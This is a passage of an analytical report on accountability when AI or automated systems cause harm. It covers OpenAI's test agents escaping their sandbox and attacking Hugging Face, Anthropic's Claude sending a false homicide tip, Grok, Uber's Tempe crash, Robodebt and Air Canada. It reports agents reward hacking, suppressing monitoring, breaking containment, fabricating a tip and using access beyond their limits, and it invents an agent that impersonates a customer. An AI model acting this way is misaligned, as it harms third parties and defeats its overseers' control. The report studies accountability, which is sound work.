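Nguyen and colleagues think that how the incident is described affects who wins in court. They argue that a model's actions reflect no intent of its own and result from processes and decisions that people made. In an accompanying report, published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, they therefore treat the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", their term for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards. Companies are already held responsible for such failures.

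They argue that an inquiry that opens by asking why the model misbehaved has accepted the company's description of the event as new and puzzling. The company can then say that nobody could have anticipated it. They warn that such investigations "risk building the company's defense for it". In their view, investigators should start instead by asking who designed the testing environment and what the managers did.

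Suppose a tank at a chemical plant bursts after the night staff have ignored three alarms. If the inspector begins with the alarms, the plant's owner has to explain why the staff ignored them. But if she first asks why the chemicals reacted as they did, the owner can bring in experts to testify that no one had ever recorded such a reaction, and the hearing may never get to the alarms.

The legal scholar Kate Klonick had made a related criticism within days of OpenAI's announcement, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She argues that the lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue.

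The Associated Press gave journalists similar advice in September 2026. It warned them that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and told them to explain who built a system and who could be affected by it. Anika Collier Navaroli reported this advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She compared the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's wireless network by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. In her view, the child was simply good at spotting patterns and had "a ton of motivation", and nobody would say that the child had escaped containment.

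The comparison is a reason not to call the agents "rogue", because the hotel had chosen a weak password. But a child is clearly an agent, and Navaroli explains this child's actions by its motivation. A hotel manager trying to prevent a repeat would need to know about both the password and the child.

Reporters have not fully taken the advice, even in stories about the lawsuit that followed. Wells (2026) wrote of "rogue OpenAI agents" in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. CalMatters kept the word in its headline, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), but put it in quotation marks. In the Associated Press's own story, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) wrote that the company's system had hacked another company "on its own". Yet all three stories make clear that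 OpenAI built the agents and that California holds it responsible.

OpenAI's description of the incident shifted in the direction that Nguyen and colleagues fear. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later came to see it as the work of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A security failure is an ordinary corporate failure with known standards, whereas misalignment sounds more like a scientific problem that the company deserves credit for studying.

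But the explanation of why the agents did it helps OpenAI's opponents at least as much as it helps OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which would support its defence in court. A few paragraphs later, it describes reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward, as a long-standing problem that OpenAI has been writing about for a decade. That record will make it hard to convince a judge that the agents' behaviour was a surprise.

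The agents' reasons also lead to earlier human decisions that the 64-day timeline misses. Somebody approved training exercises that rewarded agents for breaking out, and somebody decided to make a model more persistent and collaborative without closely monitoring how it used those abilities. The ExploitGym paper says that some of its tasks may be impossible, and an investigator might ask whether anyone at OpenAI knew this before July. Nguyen and colleagues would probably welcome these questions, since they want inquiries to cover the design environment. But nobody would have known to ask them without first learning that the cheating began with impossible tasks and grew during training.

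Their warning applies more strongly to what outsiders have been able to examine. OpenAI set the dates for Wijk and colleagues' investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, how OpenAI investigated the break-in, and how it planned to prevent another. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. To their credit, the investigators explain all this. They add that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

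As a result, three independent researchers read the agents' reasoning in great detail, while the public knows about the choices of May 26, June 27 and July 7 almost entirely from OpenAI. This is the strongest evidence in the affair for the objection that the agency framing hides people. Even without a word such as "rogue", an honest and careful investigation could leave out the managers because its subject was the agents.

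### Could OpenAI have controlled the agents?

Nguyen and colleagues also make a factual claim: "There is no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled." Whether this is true depends on what "controlled" means.

The claim is right if it means that OpenAI could have switched the agents off. On July 19, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day they had blocked anyone from starting new ones. Neither report describes agents preventing a shutdown. The stray copy still running on July 29 shows that OpenAI had lost track of what was running, which is a failure of record-keeping.

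If it means that OpenAI could have kept the agents inside the sandbox while they ran, a good deal of evidence contradicts it. On July 5 and 6 the company tried to contain them by taking the server offline, rebuilding it, cancelling the passwords and blocking the routes the agents had used. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that they could contain their agents during tests. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

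The control problem, as Bostrom and others define it, also includes getting a system to do what its makers intend. The break-in was a clear failure of control in this sense, because OpenAI intended its agents to solve hacking tasks one at a time and 700 of them attacked another company.

However, the failure resulted partly from OpenAI's choice to switch off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure what the models were capable of. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its paying customers get, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. Nguyen and colleagues could fairly cite this as evidence that people did not use the means they had to control the agents. But relying on such instructions alone would be a mistake, because a hundredfold drop would still leave about seven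 of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

The claim is true about stopping the agents but false, or at least much too strong, about containing them. Nguyen and colleagues don't need it anyway. If OpenAI could have contained the agents, it was careless not to. If it couldn't, it should not have restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers. The second charge is arguably more serious, and a prosecutor making it would have to describe the agents as hard to control.

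People who treat the incident as a loss of control have used that description to ask more of developers. METR went on to call for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask how the agents' reasoning developed, whether different copies colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Besides these questions about the model, investigators would ask which safeguards were switched on, which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. To answer these, a company would have to open its records to outsiders for weeks or months.

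Other commenters were angrier with OpenAI than the reader who wanted to honour the agent that refused. One criticised the company for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" on the investigators and then taking credit for inviting them. This commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and suggested that lawmakers compel companies to give it after serious incidents. People who see the AI systems as agents can evidently still want to read what the managers wrote to each other.

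### What OpenAI has accepted

OpenAI has not shifted blame to the agents by denying that they were its own. On July 21, Common Dreams reported, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". The company acknowledged the same day that its models had driven the attack, and that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test.

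In August, OpenAI went somewhat further, writing that certain controls had needed strengthening and that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It estimated that the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, because staff had received alerts on June 27 and July 5, and the tests had carried on or restarted.

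A change to the rules for responding to alerts is more promising. Staff who receive a serious alert are now supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, whereas in June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI almost certainly saw that the earlier practice was a problem when it made this change, but it has not written that anyone was at fault for the advice of June 27 or the restart of July 7. It says that the August report is about technical lessons and that it is still reviewing its processes separately.

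OpenAI has therefore partly explained its conduct, which is some of what accountability requires, but it has not accepted blame or liability. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

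Nguyen and colleagues doubt that OpenAI welcomes internal criticism, citing its dismissal of three researchers who had warned about its internal processes.

### The inquiries and California's lawsuit

By early November 2026, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Alabama, California, Florida and Montana had also opened their own inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues, who list these inquiries, complain that much of the public language around them is about rogue agents. If so, that language has not led officials to investigate the wrong party. Alabama's attorney general, for example, announced an investigation of OpenAI and of Altman personally, over what he called a data breach.

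California had recently passed a law on the most advanced AI systems, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older, more general laws instead. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, and on November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

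Bonta told reporters that he wanted to be "absolutely clear about who is responsible here". Wells quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." His lawyers took the same line in court. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, they dismiss "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and call the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". They allege that it was "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had decided to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. (A later section explains how courts use foreseeability.)

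Much of this fits the argument made by Nguyen and colleagues, but the same lawyers also describe the agents in terms familiar from writing on the control problem. They write that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and can take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. They refer to "OpenAI's inability to control its AI models", and quote current and former employees on the risk of an irreversible loss of control. To show that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, they have to show what the models tended to do, so California is using the agency framing as evidence for the accountability framing.

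The evidence on foreseeability is mixed but mostly favours the state. OpenAI can say that the agents got out in July through a flaw nobody knew about, and that no group of AI agents was known to have mounted such an attack before. But its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over a server by July, so they had plenty of reason to expect the agents to look for a way out, even if they may not have been able to foresee which one they would find.

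California makes two legal claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. This claim depends on what the company said and did, so the agents' motives matter little. Bonta's lawyers allege, for instance, that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. This claim depends heavily on the agents' behaviour, because testing harmless software would not endanger anyone.

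The state wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counted one violation by each of two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total up to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant would owe up to $2.5 billion.

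The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General alleges that, by the company's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI describes its own alert on July 19 and says it approached Hugging Face the next day. Bonta's lawyers also accuse the company of stonewalling, saying it answered their subpoenas with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

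These are still allegations, and as of early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling. If OpenAI's first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, the state's lawyers will be able to demand internal documents and question employees under oath, including whoever approved the restart on July 7.

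## Do companies and governments blame the machine in practice?

OpenAI never disowned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but that is one company and one incident. If talk of independent machines helps organisations escape blame, we would expect them to use it in other cases where an automated system did harm. In the cases below, which range from a fatal car crash to a false police tip, they more often blamed a person, usually someone far less powerful.

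### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that she might seek charges against Vasquez.

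*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this crash to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had only limited control over it. Blaming her protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

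Elish traces the pattern to the way automation divides up work. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and just over four minutes after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, though Airbus already knew that these sensors iced up and had begun replacing them. When automation takes over routine work, people lose practice and stop paying attention, but they still have to handle emergencies. Engineers call this the hand-off problem. Google's designers decided they could not reasonably solve it for self-driving cars and changed their plans.

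Uber relied on the operator to take over in an emergency. According to the investigators' preliminary report, as quoted by Connecticut Public (2018), the software could not brake in an emergency while it was driving, and "the system is not designed to alert the operator." Vasquez therefore had to notice the danger herself. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which Elish notes would probably have stopped the car in time. The software did not identify Herzberg as a bicycle in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the software's design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

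Vasquez told investigators that she had been monitoring the software's display and had not used her phones before the crash. The police concluded that she had been watching an episode of *The Voice*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash.

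Only the driver faced criminal charges. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits Vasquez. She had a brake pedal and probably would have had time to use it if she had been watching, so she deserved some of the blame. But after decades of research on automation, Uber could have expected one person to do this job badly, and nobody at the company faced charges for giving it to her alone.

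Hardly anyone blamed the machine. The preliminary report even stated that Uber's self-driving system had been "operating normally", meaning that it had registered no faults. The sentence "The driver was watching television" would also satisfy Brookings, since a person is the subject of the verb, but it leaves out Uber. Investigators brought Uber's decisions to light only when they described what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash and asked why nobody had designed it to brake or sound an alarm.

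Elish doesn't think every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the Therac-25 overdoses, the manufacturer got the blame. The machine's operators had no way of seeing that anything was wrong. The public didn't learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had found the fault. By contrast, television stations were showing video of Vasquez within days.

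### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a calculation too simple to be mistaken for an agent. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records, to find those who had claimed too much in welfare. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, which annual records don't show, so the scheme divided the year's income by 26, as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

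Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other half. Her tax record showed $26,000 for the year. The program spread this evenly over the whole year, which added $1,000 of income to each fortnight when she had reported none, and calculated a debt. She had to pay unless she could find payslips that were sometimes years old.

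At first, the government treated the welfare recipients as the people at fault. The scheme raised debts against more than 400,000 people. It ended in 2020, after the government conceded in the Federal Court in late 2019 that a debt of this kind was unlawful. The next government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel people to give evidence and hand over documents. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commission also found it remarkable how far public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" (quoted by Mortgage Business).

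The Commission traced the calculation to a proposal that officials put to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, in early 2015. The proposal warned that the plan might need a change in the law, but the version that later went to the cabinet stated no change was needed. The Commission found that Morrison had failed to ask why and had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison testified that officials had told him income averaging was an established practice. The Commission rejected this as untrue, according to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the record of a press conference by the minister who later became responsible for the benefits agency. Morrison rejected the Commission's findings about him.

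Stuart Robert, a later minister, publicly defended the debts with figures that the Commission said "he knew could not be right". He testified that he had privately doubted the scheme but had to support it as a cabinet member. The Commission answered that nothing compels ministers to make statements they know to be false. Neither Morrison, who pointed to his officials, nor Robert, who pointed to his cabinet colleagues, blamed the computer.

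Shorten belonged to the rival party and had a political motive to read these passages aloud, but the words were the Commission's. The Prime Minister of Australia's press release, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, likewise blames "Liberal Ministers" for ignoring years of warnings. It gives much less attention to the public servants, many of whom still worked for the government.

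Taxpayers paid for the harm. To settle a class action in 2020, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation (about A$280 a person), refund what people had repaid and cancel the remaining debts, without admitting liability. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, according to a summary of the affair that APRA (2024), a financial regulator, wrote for its own staff. The Commission also referred some people for possible civil or criminal action, but ABC News' *What did the Robodebt royal commission find* (2023) notes that their names were in a sealed volume.

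The Commission named ministers, even though the nickname "Robodebt" suggests that a robot was responsible. Although the arithmetic was simple, it took a court case, a change of government and an inquiry with legal powers to establish who had decided what, eight years after the first proposal.

### Grok's "apology"

The press reports about Grok in January 2026 are much closer to what critics of the agency framing have in mind. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with an account on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok often complied, and the results appeared publicly on X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of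 women. On December 28, Grok also produced a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16.

A few days later, a user asked Grok for "a heartfelt apology note". Grok's message began "I deeply regret an incident" and ended with an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that xAI had posted no such statement. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* describes how another user had asked for the opposite of an apology and got a defiant reply telling critics to deal with it. The two messages came within 24 hours of each other, and neither was evidence of what anyone at xAI thought or planned to do.

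Many journalists nevertheless reported the remorseful message as an apology. User Mag lists The Guardian, Newsweek, The Hill and several local television stations among the outlets that did so. Some reports suggested that Grok was fixing the problem, although neither X nor xAI had confirmed that a fix was coming.

This wording exaggerated what a chatbot is, and it could also take pressure off xAI. A reader who sees "Grok apologized" may think the responsible party has answered for the harm and stop waiting for xAI to do so. A reporter may also feel less need to press the company. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* mentions two things such a reporter could have asked about. Twelve current and former xAI workers had told Business Insider in September that they regularly came across sexual material involving children while working on Grok, and the American centre that collects reports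 of such material said that xAI had filed none in 2024.

However, the journalists made this substitution, not xAI. The company answered requests for comment with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". It benefited from headlines reporting an apology it hadn't made, but there is no sign that it planned them.

When X did respond, it talked about the users. Fortune (2026) reported a post in which X's Safety account described the action it takes against illegal content and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On January 14, about two and a half weeks after the picture of the two girls, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The company could presumably have made this change before Christmas. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From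 Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the change followed widespread criticism.

Despite the headlines, officials seem to have known whom to pursue. That month, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI.

### Blaming the user

X's warning to its users left out the people who had built and released a tool that would undress people in photographs on request, and who published the results. The warning was still fair, because a man who asks a chatbot to undress his neighbour in a photograph is plainly misusing it and has done something wrong.

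OpenAI took a similar line when Adam Raine's parents sued it over his death. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, his parents alleged that the chatbot had helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. They called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

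In its answer to the lawsuit, filed that November, OpenAI attributed the harm at least in part to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in PC Gamer). *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) lists the rules OpenAI accused him of breaking. The terms of use barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protective measures.

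OpenAI also defended the chatbot's conduct, claiming that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. If so, that bears on what caused his death, whatever one thinks of the terms of use. On the day it filed the answer, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to make its case with respect for the "complexity and nuances" of people's lives.

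Lawyers routinely list every defence that might apply, so the adjectives in the filing may not reflect OpenAI's considered view of the boy who died. But OpenAI can hardly call a use unforeseeable when its own terms forbid it. Someone who puts up a "No children" sign beside a swimming pool evidently expects children to come, and a court may ask why he left the gate open. The terms are also an example of Helen Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, ownership without liability, because OpenAI keeps control of the product while its contract assigns the risk to the user.

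"Misuse" is also an odd word for what Raine did, because it puts a suicidal teenager in the same category as a criminal who gets a chatbot to help him rob a bank. The criminal's intent to harm someone else matters, as does the possibility that he might have found another tool. With Raine, the important questions are whether OpenAI had reason to expect that vulnerable teenagers would talk to its product at length, and what it had done about that.

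Blaming misuse can therefore hide a developer's responsibility at least as well as blaming misalignment can, and it probably works better in court. It lets the company maintain that its product worked properly and that someone else was at fault. If the company blames misalignment instead, it concedes that the product behaved in a way it didn't intend, and it may then have to explain why the product was on sale. Banning anthropomorphism wouldn't correct this, because "the user broke our rules" attributes the harm to a human being.

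People might be less likely to overlook the developer's responsibility if they knew more about what it did. Carro and Lagnado's participants, who had read that the developer ignored its own test results, blamed both the developer and the user who ordered a bank hack.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer than the other organisations to writing about the machine as the one that did wrong. In October 2026 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the incidents into four categories:

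- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Claude is the subject of every item, and Anthropic's staff don't appear in any of them.

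The incident that drew the most attention happened on July 18. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of the killer, and asked the police to get in touch.

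Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's general explanation that most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That may explain the data behind a paywall, but it doesn't fit the tip, because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, open or log into accounts, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

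Anthropic thus admitted that somebody sent a model to live websites, told it to make up things to do there, and didn't forbid it to fill in forms. That explains more about the incident than any other human decision, but the model's behaviour still needs explaining. A temporary worker with the same instructions would almost certainly not have invented a murder witness, and an engineer who only added "do not submit forms" would not learn why the model did.

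The Philadelphia police said in a statement that "Technology companies must take all appropriate steps" to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip in its logs only on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). So the company took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) described the police as criticising Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, which might wrongly suggest that the company had known all along. Most of the delay was a failure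 of monitoring, which no description of the model's motives could excuse.

The harm was small, because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved in its incidents, began changing its training, and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. These remedies address both the model and the company's own practices, and Anthropic could not have arrived at all of them using only one of the two framings.

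Anthropic is less open about people in its account of some more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude gained access to four outside systems after being told that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false "due to a misconfiguration". Somebody at Anthropic or at the partner that built the tests had configured them, but the word "misconfiguration" leaves that person out, just as "bug" did in 1996.

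### Whom organisations blame

In most of these cases, the organisation or its defenders blamed people who operated, used or were subject to the system: a safety driver in Uber's case, welfare recipients in the Australian government's, and users in X's and OpenAI's. These people were easy to identify. They had not designed the system and could not have changed it, and they knew much less than the organisation did about how it worked.

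Companies, officials and investigators usually spoke well of the machine itself. Investigators found no faults registered in Uber's system, Robert vouched for the accuracy of the debts, and OpenAI counted the times ChatGPT had recommended help. A company that wants to keep selling a product has little to gain by blaming it. Critics are right that the people in charge often escape attention, but in these cases they seldom did so by presenting the machine as an independent agent. Air Canada did make a similar argument in Moffatt v. Air Canada, which the next section covers.

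Developers of the most advanced AI may be an exception. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their 2026 incidents in terms of what their models tended to do, though both also acknowledged some failings of their own. Because both companies study misalignment as part of their business, saying that a model misbehaved hurts them less than it would hurt a carmaker. As AI agents take on more work with less supervision, other companies could start to describe incidents the same way without admitting their own failings.

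Six or seven chosen cases cannot show how common this is. All of them became scandals or news stories because somebody refused to accept the first explanation. If a bank tells a customer that the computer made a mistake, and she believes it, no journalist or Royal Commission will hear of it. Blaming the machine could therefore be very common in small matters even if it is rare in famous ones. Cases in which a company admitted its mistake and paid are also missing, because they are less newsworthy. To estimate how often organisations blame the machine, researchers would have to draw incidents at random from a large set of complaints, including those that came to nothing, and record who or what each organisation blamed in its first reply.

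## Can a company plead in court that its AI acted alone?

The best-known court case in which a company denied liability for its chatbot involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduction after buying the ticket. Air Canada's staff later explained that the airline did not allow this.

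Moffatt sought C$880 from Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The airline had already admitted, as Business Law Today recounts, that the chatbot used "misleading words", but it pointed out that the correct rules were elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

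The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. In a passage the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) quotes, it wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on that website.

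Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Mondaq reports that the tribunal also thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

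The case is weaker evidence that companies blame their machines than it first appears. The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's interpretation of an argument that Air Canada had not explained. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), an employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore never had to answer a serious argument that a machine had acted independently.

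Air Canada's argument would also have failed if the chatbot had been a person. When an airline clerk carelessly misinforms a passenger, the airline is usually liable, because the clerk speaks for it. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, so calling the chatbot an agent would have given the tribunal another reason to make the airline pay.

### The defence that California removed

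California has ruled out better-prepared versions of the argument. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves as a reason for it in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

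*Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as Krell introduced it, covered only defendants who had developed or used the AI. Legislators added those who had modified it, which extended the bill to firms that adapt another company's model.

Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also show that somebody else was at fault, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In the invented hospital from the first section, the developer could not plead that the chatbot chose the dose by itself, but it could still argue that something else had damaged the child's kidneys, that nobody could have expected a nurse to type a weight in pounds, or that the hospital was at fault for dropping the second check. A company could still blame the user, as OpenAI did when Adam Raine's parents sued it.

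The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may change less than its supporters hope, because the defence it bars was never strong. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Under that rule, a careless company was liable however independently its software behaved. Companies that had taken care could usually defend themselves without mentioning autonomy. The ban does save victims from having to argue the point, which helps those who cannot afford much of a lawyer's time.

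### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

Autonomy can still help a defendant, because an independent machine may do things nobody expected. A victim suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and caused the harm as a result. The law doesn't require people to guard against dangers that a reasonable person would not have anticipated.

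Courts usually ask whether a careful person would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him badly. The judges held the workmen's employer liable anyway, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. By the same reasoning, it may not help OpenAI in California's lawsuit that its agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

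In this invented case, an AI agent pursues a harmless goal by harmful means. A florist asks the agent to rent a refrigerated van for a wedding on Saturday, but every van in town is taken. The rental company's online calendar shows that a pharmacy has booked one. The agent emails the company in the pharmacy's name, cancels the booking and rents the van for the florist. The pharmacy, which was moving its stock that day, loses $40,000 worth of insulin to the heat.

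The pharmacy sues the florist and the agent's developer for negligence. The florist probably wins, since she used a popular product for an ordinary errand and had no reason to think it would impersonate anyone. The case against the developer depends on what it knew or should have found out. If the developer's tests had shown the agent posing as other customers when it ran out of options, a court would probably make the developer pay, because it could have trained the agent differently or made the agent ask permission before sending such messages.

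But suppose that the developer had tried the agent on thousands of bookings, hired outside testers, and found nothing of the kind. It might then convince the court that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm. Nobody would have been at fault, and the pharmacy would have to bear the loss itself. (The next section discusses whether this is the responsibility gap that philosophers describe.)

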